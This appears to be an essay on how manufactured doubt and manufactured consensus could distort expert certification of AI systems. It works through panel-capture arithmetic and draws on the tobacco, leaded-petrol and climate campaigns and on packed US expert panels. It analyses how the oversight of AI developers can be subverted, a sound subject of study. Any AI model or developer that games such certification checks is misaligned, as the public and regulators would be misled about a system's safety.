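# Manufactured doubt and manufactured consensus as threats to AI safety certification

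## What a safety verdict on AI is and how it can be distorted

AI safety certification is a proposed practice in which experts examine an advanced AI system and declare whether it is safe enough to use. Other industries have long had similar checks, such as financial audits and laboratory tests of consumer products before sale. A *safety verdict* is a formal finding by a body of experts that an AI system, or a class of them, is or is not safe enough for a stated use. *Certification* is the issuing of a favourable verdict. The stated use matters because experts might accept a model for answering customers' questions behind a company's filters but reject the same model for operating a power grid unsupervised.

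Nobody can certify that an AI system will never do harm, so the experts' task is narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Both jobs require information that the company does not publish. The proposal covers "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Organisations outside the developer that test its AI systems or check its safety claims are called *third-party evaluators*.

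A certificate can be strong or weak, and Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at level one and considered levels three and four not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, so a certificate issued at today's standard would rest partly on the developer's own claims. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. Even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

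Experts may have to give a verdict while they still disagree, partly because the evidence that would settle the question may come only from an accident. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. By their account, the good record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence because no past data exist to calibrate them. Experts may also have little time to reach a verdict. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new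 AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Few scientific disputes end in a month, but waiting longer does harm whichever side is right, because people either go without a useful system or keep using a dangerous one.

Any procedure therefore needs rules for a split panel. The *roster* is the people entitled to sit or vote on a verdict. The *threshold* is the number of votes a verdict needs. It might be a majority, a supermajority such as two-thirds, or unanimity, which gives each member a veto. The *default outcome* is what happens to the system if the experts reach no verdict.

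### Errors and interests

A panel can err by declaring a dangerous system safe (a *false clearance*) or by denying a safe system a favourable verdict (a *false block*). Somebody usually stands to gain from either mistake. An *interested party* is anyone who gains or loses from the verdict, such as a developer, rival, investor, donor, government or campaign.

The label is not an accusation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised a White House agreement with AI companies for a loophole in its provision for outside audits. The article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells the kind of AI audits she discusses. She may well be right about the loophole, even though her firm would gain from stricter audit rules.

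A *conflict of interest* is a tie, usually financial or personal, that could bias an expert's judgement, and *recusal* means stepping aside because of one. A *captured member* is a panel member who votes as an interested party wishes, whatever the evidence. Many experts with conflicts are not captured. *Panel packing* means choosing members for the conclusion the chooser expects them to reach. It doesn't require captured members, because the chooser can get the desired verdict by filling the panel with sincere optimists or sincere pessimists. Recusal rules will not catch this when those members have no conflicts to declare.

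*Manufactured doubt* is uncertainty or disagreement that an interested party produces or exaggerates to keep experts from reaching a conclusion. *Manufactured consensus* is apparent expert agreement that someone produces by selecting, paying or excluding experts. Each can concern a system's danger or its safety, which gives four cases.

### Four ways to distort a verdict

Manufactured doubt about danger is the most familiar distortion, because tobacco companies used it against the evidence that smoking kills. Its purpose is to delay restrictions. Suppose evaluators report that a model already on sale can help amateurs break into hospital networks. The developer pays consultants to dispute the design of the tests, then calls for a larger study, and keeps earning money from the model for another year while regulators wait. The delay also benefits the developer's investors, rivals whose own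 models would fall under the same restriction, and a government that uses the model or wants its national industry to stay ahead of another country's.

The same technique can keep a safe system off the market. Suppose a small company seeks clearance for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. A larger competitor funds a series of papers, each on a new hypothetical misuse, and the panel keeps asking for further tests until the applicant runs out of money. Manufactured doubt has then kept the model off the market, although no one has proved it dangerous. The competitor benefits most obviously, but so do people campaigning against the technology and a government that wants to keep such models out of foreign hands.

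Companies already argue over which rivals AI rules would favour. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open models, arguing that these would leave the market to a few closed companies. All three have a stake in the outcome. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complained that large companies had read the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing models, while most open-source developers had not.

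Agreement that a system is safe is harder to manufacture than doubt. A developer might approach five evaluators, learn which two run the least demanding tests, hire those two and announce that independent experts agree. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. They note that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A manufactured consensus on safety benefits the developer, any investor about to sell shares, a ministry in a hurry to deploy the system, and an evaluator hoping for next year's contract.

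Manufactured consensus that a system is dangerous might begin with a donor who wants a ban. The donor convenes a panel, invites only researchers who already support a ban, and sends their unanimous report to legislators. The report helps the donor's campaign, and it may also give a government a respectable reason to shut out a foreign product. A leading developer may benefit too if the resulting restrictions hold back competitors who are catching up.

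That last possibility explains some of the suspicion around Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who called for slower AI development in September 2026. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Because a company can profit from a true warning, neither point settles whether the warnings are correct.

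### Why the default outcome decides whom doubt serves

Manufactured doubt works by preventing a verdict, so who it helps depends on what happens without one. It helps the developer if companies may release systems unless experts object, but it helps anyone who wants to stop a release if a favourable verdict is required first.

Capturing one expert can be enough to block a safety verdict. Suppose a panel of nine experts needs six votes for any verdict, favourable or unfavourable. Six members believe that a system is dangerous and three believe that it is safe, so the panel would declare it unsafe. If the developer captures one of the six, who switches sides, the vote becomes five to four and the panel reaches no verdict. Where release is the default, the dangerous system goes on sale. The practical result is the same as a false clearance, although the panel has not declared the system safe.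 Where release needs approval, the developer still cannot release the system and must capture two more members to reach six favourable votes.

The sums reverse when the system is really safe, six members see that it is, and a rival wants it stopped:

| Default outcome | Members a developer must capture to get a dangerous system released | Members an opponent must capture to keep a safe system off the market |
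|---|---|---|
| Release unless experts object | 1 | 3 |
| No release without a favourable verdict | 3 | 1 |

Other thresholds change these numbers. Under a simple majority, nine members who all vote cannot deadlock, so the default never applies. Where deadlock is possible, whoever writes the default also decides which side has the easier task. A compromise default, such as release to a short list of vetted customers, makes this choice less stark but does not eliminate it.

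Release is formally the default in the United States. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). However, according to 高, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national-security risk in a model. If she is right, a model's release depends in practice on what officials think of it, and a rival that can make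 them doubt its safety may get it held back even though the framework gives them no power to block it.

### Telling honest dissent from manufactured dissent

Experts disagree about AI for ordinary reasons, and a procedure that assumed every dissenter was paid to disagree would lose some of the people most likely to spot a mistake. The useful test is what would change a dissenter's position. If the dissenter is honest, new evidence should be able to change it, but a change of funder alone should not.

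An expert might oppose clearing a model because its developer ran too few tests for deceptive behaviour. If the developer then runs the missing tests and the model passes, an expert who follows the evidence will withdraw the objection or name a specific fault in the new tests. One whose opinion depends on who is paying will keep raising new objections, while accepting less thorough testing of the sponsor's own model.

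Outsiders can rarely apply this test because they see each expert with only one payer and one body of evidence. Payers also seek out experts who already agree with them. These experts pass the test individually, since the money brings their view more attention without changing it, but the public still gets a distorted picture of how many experts share that view.

Much of the information that would help detect a distorted verdict is private. Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 article by seventeen authors who wanted AI policy to meet a high evidentiary standard, and found that it had left out the for-profit affiliations of five of them. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. This was a failure to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not show that the affiliations changed what any of the five wrote. Brundage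 and colleagues also observe that readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

Wording is also a poor guide to whether a call for more evidence is sincere. Casper and colleagues print three such calls with the subject blanked out and invite readers to guess where each came from. One is a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third is a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The three sound much alike. This supports the warning that calls for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it is weak grounds for suspecting any particular speaker, because someone with honest doubts about thin evidence would use the same words. Casper and colleagues also caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence-based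 AI policy as one camp. An outsider can ask dissenters to say beforehand which result would change their minds, and then watch how they respond if it arrives.

### Where certification stands in December 2026

The White House's procedures for frontier AI remain voluntary. Officials finished the review framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it exempts open-weight models. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which companies should set up internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and an oversight committee of the board. Mascellino (2026),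 in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described how groups were already competing that month over who would do the outside evaluating. Google has suggested an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits, according to 高. Amodei's November essay goes further, proposing legislation that would require government agencies, or third parties they license, to test frontier models for dangers including biological and cyber risks and loss of control, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Under this proposal, the government could block a model's release, or a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public were unacceptable, subject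 to a defined administrative process. This power is weaker than a licensing rule because companies could release models by default unless the law also made them wait for a favourable result. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton's magazine, *Newsweek*, that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

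## How tobacco, lead and oil companies produced doubt, from their own records

Lawsuits, leaks and archives have opened some of the tobacco, lead and oil industries' private papers, giving outsiders a rare view of how companies decide to influence experts. Historians can now compare what company scientists wrote to each other with what the companies told the public. The tobacco records are by far the most extensive. According to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), early batches came from an anonymous source, Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies. Fewer records are available on lead, and much of that history comes from scientists and officials who fought the industry.

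### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, alarmed by new studies linking smoking to lung cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to the 15th, and TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* to the 14th. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which wanted them to agree not to advertise any brand as less dangerous than the others. Such advertising would have conceded that ordinary cigarettes were harmful.

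John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, also wanted the tobacco industry to become a major sponsor of medical research. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who says this was shrewd because paying for new studies implied that the existing ones were inadequate and made the companies look like participants in science instead of its opponents.

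On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was to blame, that nobody had proved smoking was a cause, and that numerous scientists questioned the statistics linking smoking to the disease. They also promised to pay for research, which a respected scientist would run and a board of disinterested scientists would advise on. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee for this purpose and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research.

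The council did pay for real science. By the companies' count, it spent more than $300 million between 1954 and 1999 on 1,335 grants, which led to at least 6,400 publications. Some grant holders reported links between smoking and disease, and the Surgeon General's reports cited council-funded work hundreds of times. But much of the money went to research on other possible causes of illness, and TobaccoTactics lists heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones and stress among them. These subjects were legitimate, but even an accurate study of stress and heart disease could give the industry another cause to cite when someone blamed cigarettes.

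From 1966 to 1990 the council also administered "special projects", which the companies funded for use in lawsuits and before regulators. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later tried the government's case against the industry, found that company lawyers directed these projects to get favourable results. Lawyers sometimes intervened in ordinary grants too. In 1978 the council's lawyers advised against funding a study of nicotine and the nervous system. Sheldon Sommers, one of its scientific advisers, protested and suggested renaming the council the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research. The council funded the study two months later.

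Tobacco companies publicly denied what their own scientists were finding. In 1956, researchers at R.J. Reynolds reported isolating benzpyrene, a potent carcinogen, from cigarette smoke. The following year, the industry committee told the press that scientists had failed to isolate it. A 1962 Reynolds report called the evidence against cigarette smoke overwhelming, yet a 1984 company press release still described the link between smoking and disease as an open controversy.

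The most famous document of the campaign is a 1969 Brown & Williamson paper containing the line "Doubt is our product". Its author explained that doubt was the best means of competing with the facts about smoking and disease in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes the paper as a proposal for advertisements, which the company then developed for its KOOL brand and tested on focus groups. SourceWatch guesses that a marketing supervisor named Robert Pittman wrote it. The objectives filed with it call the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction" and refer to a great libel against the cigarette. The papers prove that Brown & Williamson's marketing staff planned to create a controversy. They do not prove that the author privately thought cigarettes were deadly, although people usually quote the line as a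 confession.

A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, is better evidence of a deliberate policy. Panzer told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the quotation from the court's findings.

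The United States government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. After a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for more than 50 years, suppressed research and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She left Liggett, the smallest defendant, out of her final order because she thought it unlikely to break the law again. A 1998 legal settlement had already dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, and Kessler barred the companies from re-creating it in another form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

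### Lead

The dispute over leaded petrol began thirty years before the Plaza meeting. Tetraethyl lead is an additive that stops engines from "knocking", and General Motors and Standard Oil sold it through a joint company, Ethyl. In October 1924, workers making it at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became violently insane. Seven died and 33 were hospitalised, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, and at least twelve more died at other plants.

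The deaths showed that the concentrated additive could kill workers making it, but did not settle whether traces of lead in exhaust would harm the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in April 1925 that poisoning from exhaust would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anybody noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) also quotes his testimony the next month that almost no ordinary doctor would recognise a mild case.

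After that hearing the Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven scientists and asked them to report by 1 January 1926 if possible. They had about seven months to study a poison that Henderson expected to act over years. On 17 January they reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. Two days later a second conference that included industry representatives adopted the report unanimously. The committee had also asked for further studies paid for by Congress, but nobody funded or carried them out, as the paediatrician Dana Best told the Senate (Best (2004), in *Oversight on D.C. Drinking Water*). The provisional finding became permanent because sale was the default and no one was required to produce more evidence.

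The industry did most of the research that followed. Its leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl and ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industries had founded the laboratory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*. Kehoe's rule was that critics had to prove actual harm, rather than just expect it, before anyone restricted the product. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces the rule to 1925 and argues that it led to the lead industry regulating itself.

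This rule, which sounds like ordinary scientific caution on its own, was a problem because the industry benefited from a lack of data and also controlled most of the research that could produce it. The industry was the main funder of research on lead and health, and it could require scientists to get its approval before publishing. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, say that most published studies of leaded petrol favoured the industry until the early 1970s. Both men had drafted the regulation that the industry fought, so they are partisan but well-placed witnesses. The government also depended on the industry. When a Public Health Service committee considered a request to raise the limit on lead in petrol, the tetraethyl lead industry prepared the health section of the committee's report, and officials supplied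 an abstract.

A report of "no evidence of harm" meant little under this arrangement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sponsored laboratory would report no harm 95% of the time if lead were safe and 85% of the time if it were dangerous, because it studies the wrong people or drops awkward projects. Someone who began with even odds should be only 53% confident that lead is safe after such a report. If an independent laboratory would also report no harm 95% of the time if lead were safe, but only 20% of the time if it were dangerous, the same report from it should make that person 83% confident.

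Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), broke the monopoly from outside medicine. Using extremely clean laboratory methods he had developed to measure tiny amounts of lead, he found industrial lead almost everywhere. Kehoe had treated the lead in people with no unusual exposure as natural and therefore tolerable. Patterson argued that it was typical but not natural, because those people had been breathing and eating industrial lead too. According to Caltech, he estimated in 1965 that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. By Patterson's own account, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then stopped funding him.

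The attacks on Patterson's work affected even officials who believed him. In the early 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought he was probably right, but it left his studies out of its case for regulation. Bridbord and Hanson say the main reason was that nobody could use his findings to calculate how much harm a given amount of lead in petrol did. They also feared that, after such a prominent campaign against him, a successful court challenge to his studies could overturn the whole regulation. The agency relied instead on a broad set of newer findings about lead in dirt and dust.

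The EPA also read the Clean Air Act of 1970 as allowing precautions without irrefutable evidence of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. The industry fought the EPA's plan to regulate lead in petrol. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, industry representatives tried to discredit Bridbord with the head of the agency, and a delegation argued that people needed lead for healthy growth. The EPA issued its rule in December 1973. Three appeal judges set it aside in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976. The share of young American children with high blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Controls on lead in paint and food contributed, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the decline to reducing lead in petrol.

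In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatric researcher, reported that among children with no symptoms of lead poisoning, those with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on tests of intelligence and language. Six months later an industry research organisation asked for his data, and he refused. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist, criticised the study in a journal and before the EPA, which reviewed it and confirmed his findings. In 1991 she and another psychologist, both of whom had given expert testimony for the tetraethyl lead industry, accused him of scientific misconduct. The lawyer who filed the complaint worked for a firm with links to Ethyl. A University of Pittsburgh committee unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

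This account comes from a sympathetic profile by Liza Gross, printed in Needleman (2008), *The Case of Deborah Rice*. It shows that the accusers had ties to the industry and that the charge failed. But asking for the data was reasonable, and an honest critic would have done the same.

### Climate

The Global Climate Coalition, founded in 1989, was a group of oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations that opposed mandatory cuts in greenhouse gases. It told politicians and journalists that the role of these gases in climate change was not well understood. But in 1995 its technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and of a possible human influence on climate, was well established and "cannot be denied". Andrew Revkin reported this in *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (2009), using papers from a lawsuit over car emissions. The advisers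 had also examined climate contrarians' arguments and found them unconvincing, but the coalition removed that passage before circulating the document. The advisers did consider forecasts of the amount and timing of warming uncertain, so the coalition's public doubts had some basis, but it extended them to a point its advisers considered settled.

In April 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, which included staff from Exxon and Chevron, drafted a plan for influencing opinion on climate science. The team defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in the science and those uncertainties had become conventional wisdom. It proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists with no long record in the climate debate, and to spend millions of dollars on publicity and a new information centre. An environmental group obtained the draft, and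 the *New York Times* reported it that month. Because the plan was only a draft, it is better evidence of what the team wanted than of what anyone later did.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares temperature projections that Exxon's scientists recorded in internal documents and journal articles from 1977 to 2003 with observed temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched independent academic and government projections. Their average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the prospect of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

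Nobody in 1980 could have known how accurate the projections would be, so their accuracy does not prove that Exxon's executives were certain. The projections' agreement with outside research matters more, because it means that executives who stressed how unreliable climate models were could not have been drawing on better private forecasts. ExxonMobil has answered that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. Its scientists published much of this research openly, so the charge against the company rests on the contrast between that research and its public messages.

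### The steps in order

The three industries faced different evidence and different opponents, but five steps recur. They appear below in the order in which each becomes useful, though in practice they overlapped.

1. Fund real research that draws attention away from the product. From 1979 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, oversaw a research programme for R.J. Reynolds that gave away about $45 million. One recipient was Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions. Research of this quality earned the company goodwill and left the evidence on smoking exactly where it was.

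2. Demand a higher standard of proof. The standard can rise as evidence accumulates. The Frank Statement asked for proof that smoking causes lung cancer. By 2000, Brown & Williamson was telling visitors to its website that nobody could verify that smoking had caused any particular person's illness. Population statistics can show that smoking causes most lung cancer without identifying which smokers would have stayed healthy, so no further study could have met that demand.

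3. Recruit people with credentials. The skills moved between industries along with the people. The sugar industry had set up its own research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records.

4. Conceal the sponsor, or at least put some distance between the sponsor and the message. Kehoe spoke from a university laboratory. Tobacco companies openly admitted funding their council, but a pamphlet of 1968 described more than 300 of its studies as independent, and readers could not see the lawyers behind the special projects. The petroleum institute's draft would have put unfamiliar scientists in front of journalists.

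5. Attack individuals who publish anyway. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition accused Ben Santer, a lead author of an international climate report, of altering his chapter to remove doubts. Seitz repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. Santer's co-authors and the report's organisers replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required.

A rival could take the same five steps against a safe product. A milder version of this occurred in the lead dispute, when opponents of the EPA's rule argued that refiners would replace lead with aromatic compounds that cause cancer. This was a fair question about the substitutes, but also a convenient argument for keeping lead in gasoline.

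### How the same campaigns produced agreement

For forty years the lead industry had little need to produce doubt because there was something close to a consensus in its favour. It funded the main laboratory, influenced what scientists could publish and supplied health material to government. An official who read the literature in 1960 would have found most of it reassuring. As late as the early 1970s the federal health secretary, Elliot Richardson, wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. The National Academy of Sciences released a report on airborne lead in 1972, with several industry-linked experts on its panel, and the industry used the report to support the same claim.

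Independent scientists had published the case against smoking before the tobacco companies organised, so the companies could at best hope to keep the central question unsettled. They still agreed among themselves to present a common front, which is why consumers saw every manufacturer dispute the evidence. The day after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the Tobacco Institute's executive committee agreed that unity was of prime importance and that a company acting alone, particularly in its advertising, would expose the rest.

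A 1998 petition did something similar for climate. Thousands of people with science degrees signed a statement that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. A small institute in Oregon ran the petition, not an oil company. Seitz wrote the covering letter, and the organisers enclosed an article laid out like a paper in the National Academy's journal. The academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition. Most signers presumably meant what they signed, but the petition gave the misleading impression that they were a fair sample of people who study the climate.

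These cases suggest that whether an industry manufactures doubt or consensus depends on who holds the evidence. An industry that controls most of the research can present agreement that its product is safe. Once outsiders have good data, it has to argue that the matter is still open. The lead industry made this switch after Patterson's and Needleman's research. Mielke cites a 1974 paper by Ethyl employees that attributed nearly all the lead in dirt around houses to paint. His later study of Baltimore gardens found that high lead readings were concentrated in the inner city, and his work in Minnesota linked lead in soil to traffic and to children's blood lead.

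### What internal records can prove

Companies' internal records are strong evidence of what particular people knew, planned and hid, and they show it more directly than any survey or statistical study could. For example, the Reynolds scientists had isolated benzpyrene, but the industry's press release said that nobody had.

A company's intention is harder to establish than one employee's. The tobacco companies argued at trial that the government had pooled the knowledge of scientists, lawyers and executives who had little to do with one another's statements. They also said that Brandt, testifying for the government, had accepted that the 1953 agreement was to do independent science. Kessler ruled against them on extensive evidence from the following decades. Even so, the executives at the Plaza may have half believed that research would clear their product, so it is safer to judge them by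 their later conduct than by guesses about what they believed in 1953.

The companies' records also cannot show how many years of delay a campaign caused, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, asks why it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. The industry's campaign is part of the answer, but before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975, and this would eventually have removed most lead from petrol even without health concerns. Climate policy faced high costs and disagreement between countries, and American cigarette consumption per adult began to fall in the mid-1960s while the tobacco campaign was at full strength.

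We also can't estimate from these archives how many companies run such campaigns, although the three industries show that companies can run them for decades. Courts open a company's files because somebody has accused it of doing harm. A manufacturer that accepted bad news and withdrew its product would have given people little reason to sue, and one that used the same methods to defend a safe product would probably have escaped attention too.

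### The trouble with the label

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway popularised the phrase "merchants of doubt" with their 2010 book of that title. Critics worry that the phrase makes it easy to dismiss any scientist one disagrees with. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has a reliable test for distinguishing harmful dissent from useful dissent. Motives are hard to see, and people with bad motives can make good arguments. If scientists fear the label, some will keep sound objections to themselves.

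The historical record supports part of this worry. Many public health scientists resisted the EPA's lead rule because they thought that paint was the greater danger to children and that a fight over petrol would take money away from dealing with it. Bridbord and Hanson had every reason to resent these scientists, but they describe the industry as adept at cultivating the scientists' support and do not suggest that it bought that support. Howard (2011), in *The Polluters*, a review of a history of the chemical industry, likewise notes that many who helped polluters were intelligent, well-meaning scientists who believed they knew best how to manage pollution.

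Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, is a harder case because he took tobacco money but raised a serious objection. In the 1950s, while taking consulting fees from British tobacco manufacturers, he argued that some inherited trait might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. His argument and the reply to it can both be judged without regard to the fees. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, showed that a hidden trait could explain this difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found a trait that came close.

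Oreskes and Conway answer that they identify their subjects by conduct, not opinion. The small group of physicists they follow, including Seitz, did little original research on the science they disputed. They moved from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone layer and climate, made their case more in newspapers than in journals, and repeated claims after other scientists had refuted them. This reply is fair but incomplete. Most of the conduct can be checked publicly, but Oreskes and Conway also conclude that hostility to government regulation drove these men more than money did. If so, they were probably sincere, and "merchants" is the wrong word for them. The word fits the sponsors better. A company that knew of Cornfield's reply and kept advertising Fisher's objection as unanswered would have been selling doubt, whatever Fisher believed.

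## Expert panels that were packed, lobbied or purged

The tobacco, lead and oil companies put most of their effort into research and publicity. Officials often ask a panel of experts to review the research before making a decision, and a dozen panel members are easier to influence than a whole profession. An interested party can get its friends appointed, have its critics removed, or supply the evidence the panel reads. Six American cases between 1972 and 2026 show these methods in use. In five, the pressure favored industries whose products critics considered harmful. In the sixth, it worked against vaccines that earlier panels had recommended for years.

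### Seating friends

In the early 1970s, while preparing its rule on lead in petrol, the EPA commissioned an assessment of lead in the air from the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academy of Sciences that writes reports for the government. The council chose the panel, and the lead industry quoted the resulting 1972 report in its own defence. According to Bridbord and Hanson, some panel members, consultants and contributors had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries or had received their support. The EPA had wanted an independent analysis and doubted that this was one, so it did not rely on the report.

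Governments convene expert panels so that other people can trust the answer without redoing the work. The EPA could not trust this panel's answer, although Bridbord and Hanson do not point to a scientific mistake in the report, and a panel with industry ties can still be right.

The EPA consulted more widely instead. It printed seven questions in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and circulated them among scientists. One was how hazardous settled lead dust was to children. Some of the answers exposed weaknesses in the equation the EPA had used to link lead in air to lead in blood, and the agency gave up the air-lead target it had based on that equation. In 1975 the federal health department, which had fought the rule, formed its own committee, and that committee also recommended phasing lead out of petrol.

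Thirty years later, the dispute was over how much lead in a child's blood should count as too much. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had set the level at 30 micrograms per decilitre in 1975 and lowered it to 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. In October 2002, its advisory committee on childhood lead poisoning was due to discuss lowering it again. CDC staff had proposed new members, as usual, but a few weeks before the meeting the office of the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, rejected their nominees and appointed five people of its own choosing. A former chair of the committee said no secretary had done this before.

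The fullest account is *Lead Poisoning Prevention Panel Influenced by Industry* (2002) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that considers the episode political interference. It says that all five were likely to oppose a stricter standard and that at least two had financial ties to the lead industry. William Banner, a toxicologist from Oklahoma, was a paid expert witness for the industry's trade association. He had testified that studies had never adequately shown cognitive harm in children below 70 micrograms, seven times the official level. Kimberly Thompson of Harvard had at least 22 funders with a financial interest in the committee's work, two of them defendants in a lawsuit over lead paint.

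The government denied that anything improper had happened. A spokesman said that the health department appointed about 450 scientists a year to some 258 panels, considered recommendations from inside and outside government, and was not bound by an agency's nominations. An official told the October meeting that a review of the members' financial disclosure forms had found no conflict of interest, according to the minutes (CDC, *Advisory Committee on Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention Meeting*, 2002). The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges that the vetting found nothing that legally barred Banner or Kimberly Thompson from serving.

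Two details complicate the accusation of packing. The advocacy group says that Thompson's office dismissed Michael Weitzman, a paediatrician whom CDC staff had planned to nominate as chair. But the minutes list him among four members whose terms had recently expired, so the office seems to have declined to reappoint him, which is milder than dismissing him. Another of the five appointees, Sergio Piomelli, is an odd choice for anyone trying to protect the lead industry. Bridbord and Hanson name him among the scientists whose support made it possible to remove lead from petrol. At the October meeting he urged the CDC to send health officers to find the places where lead was poisoning children.

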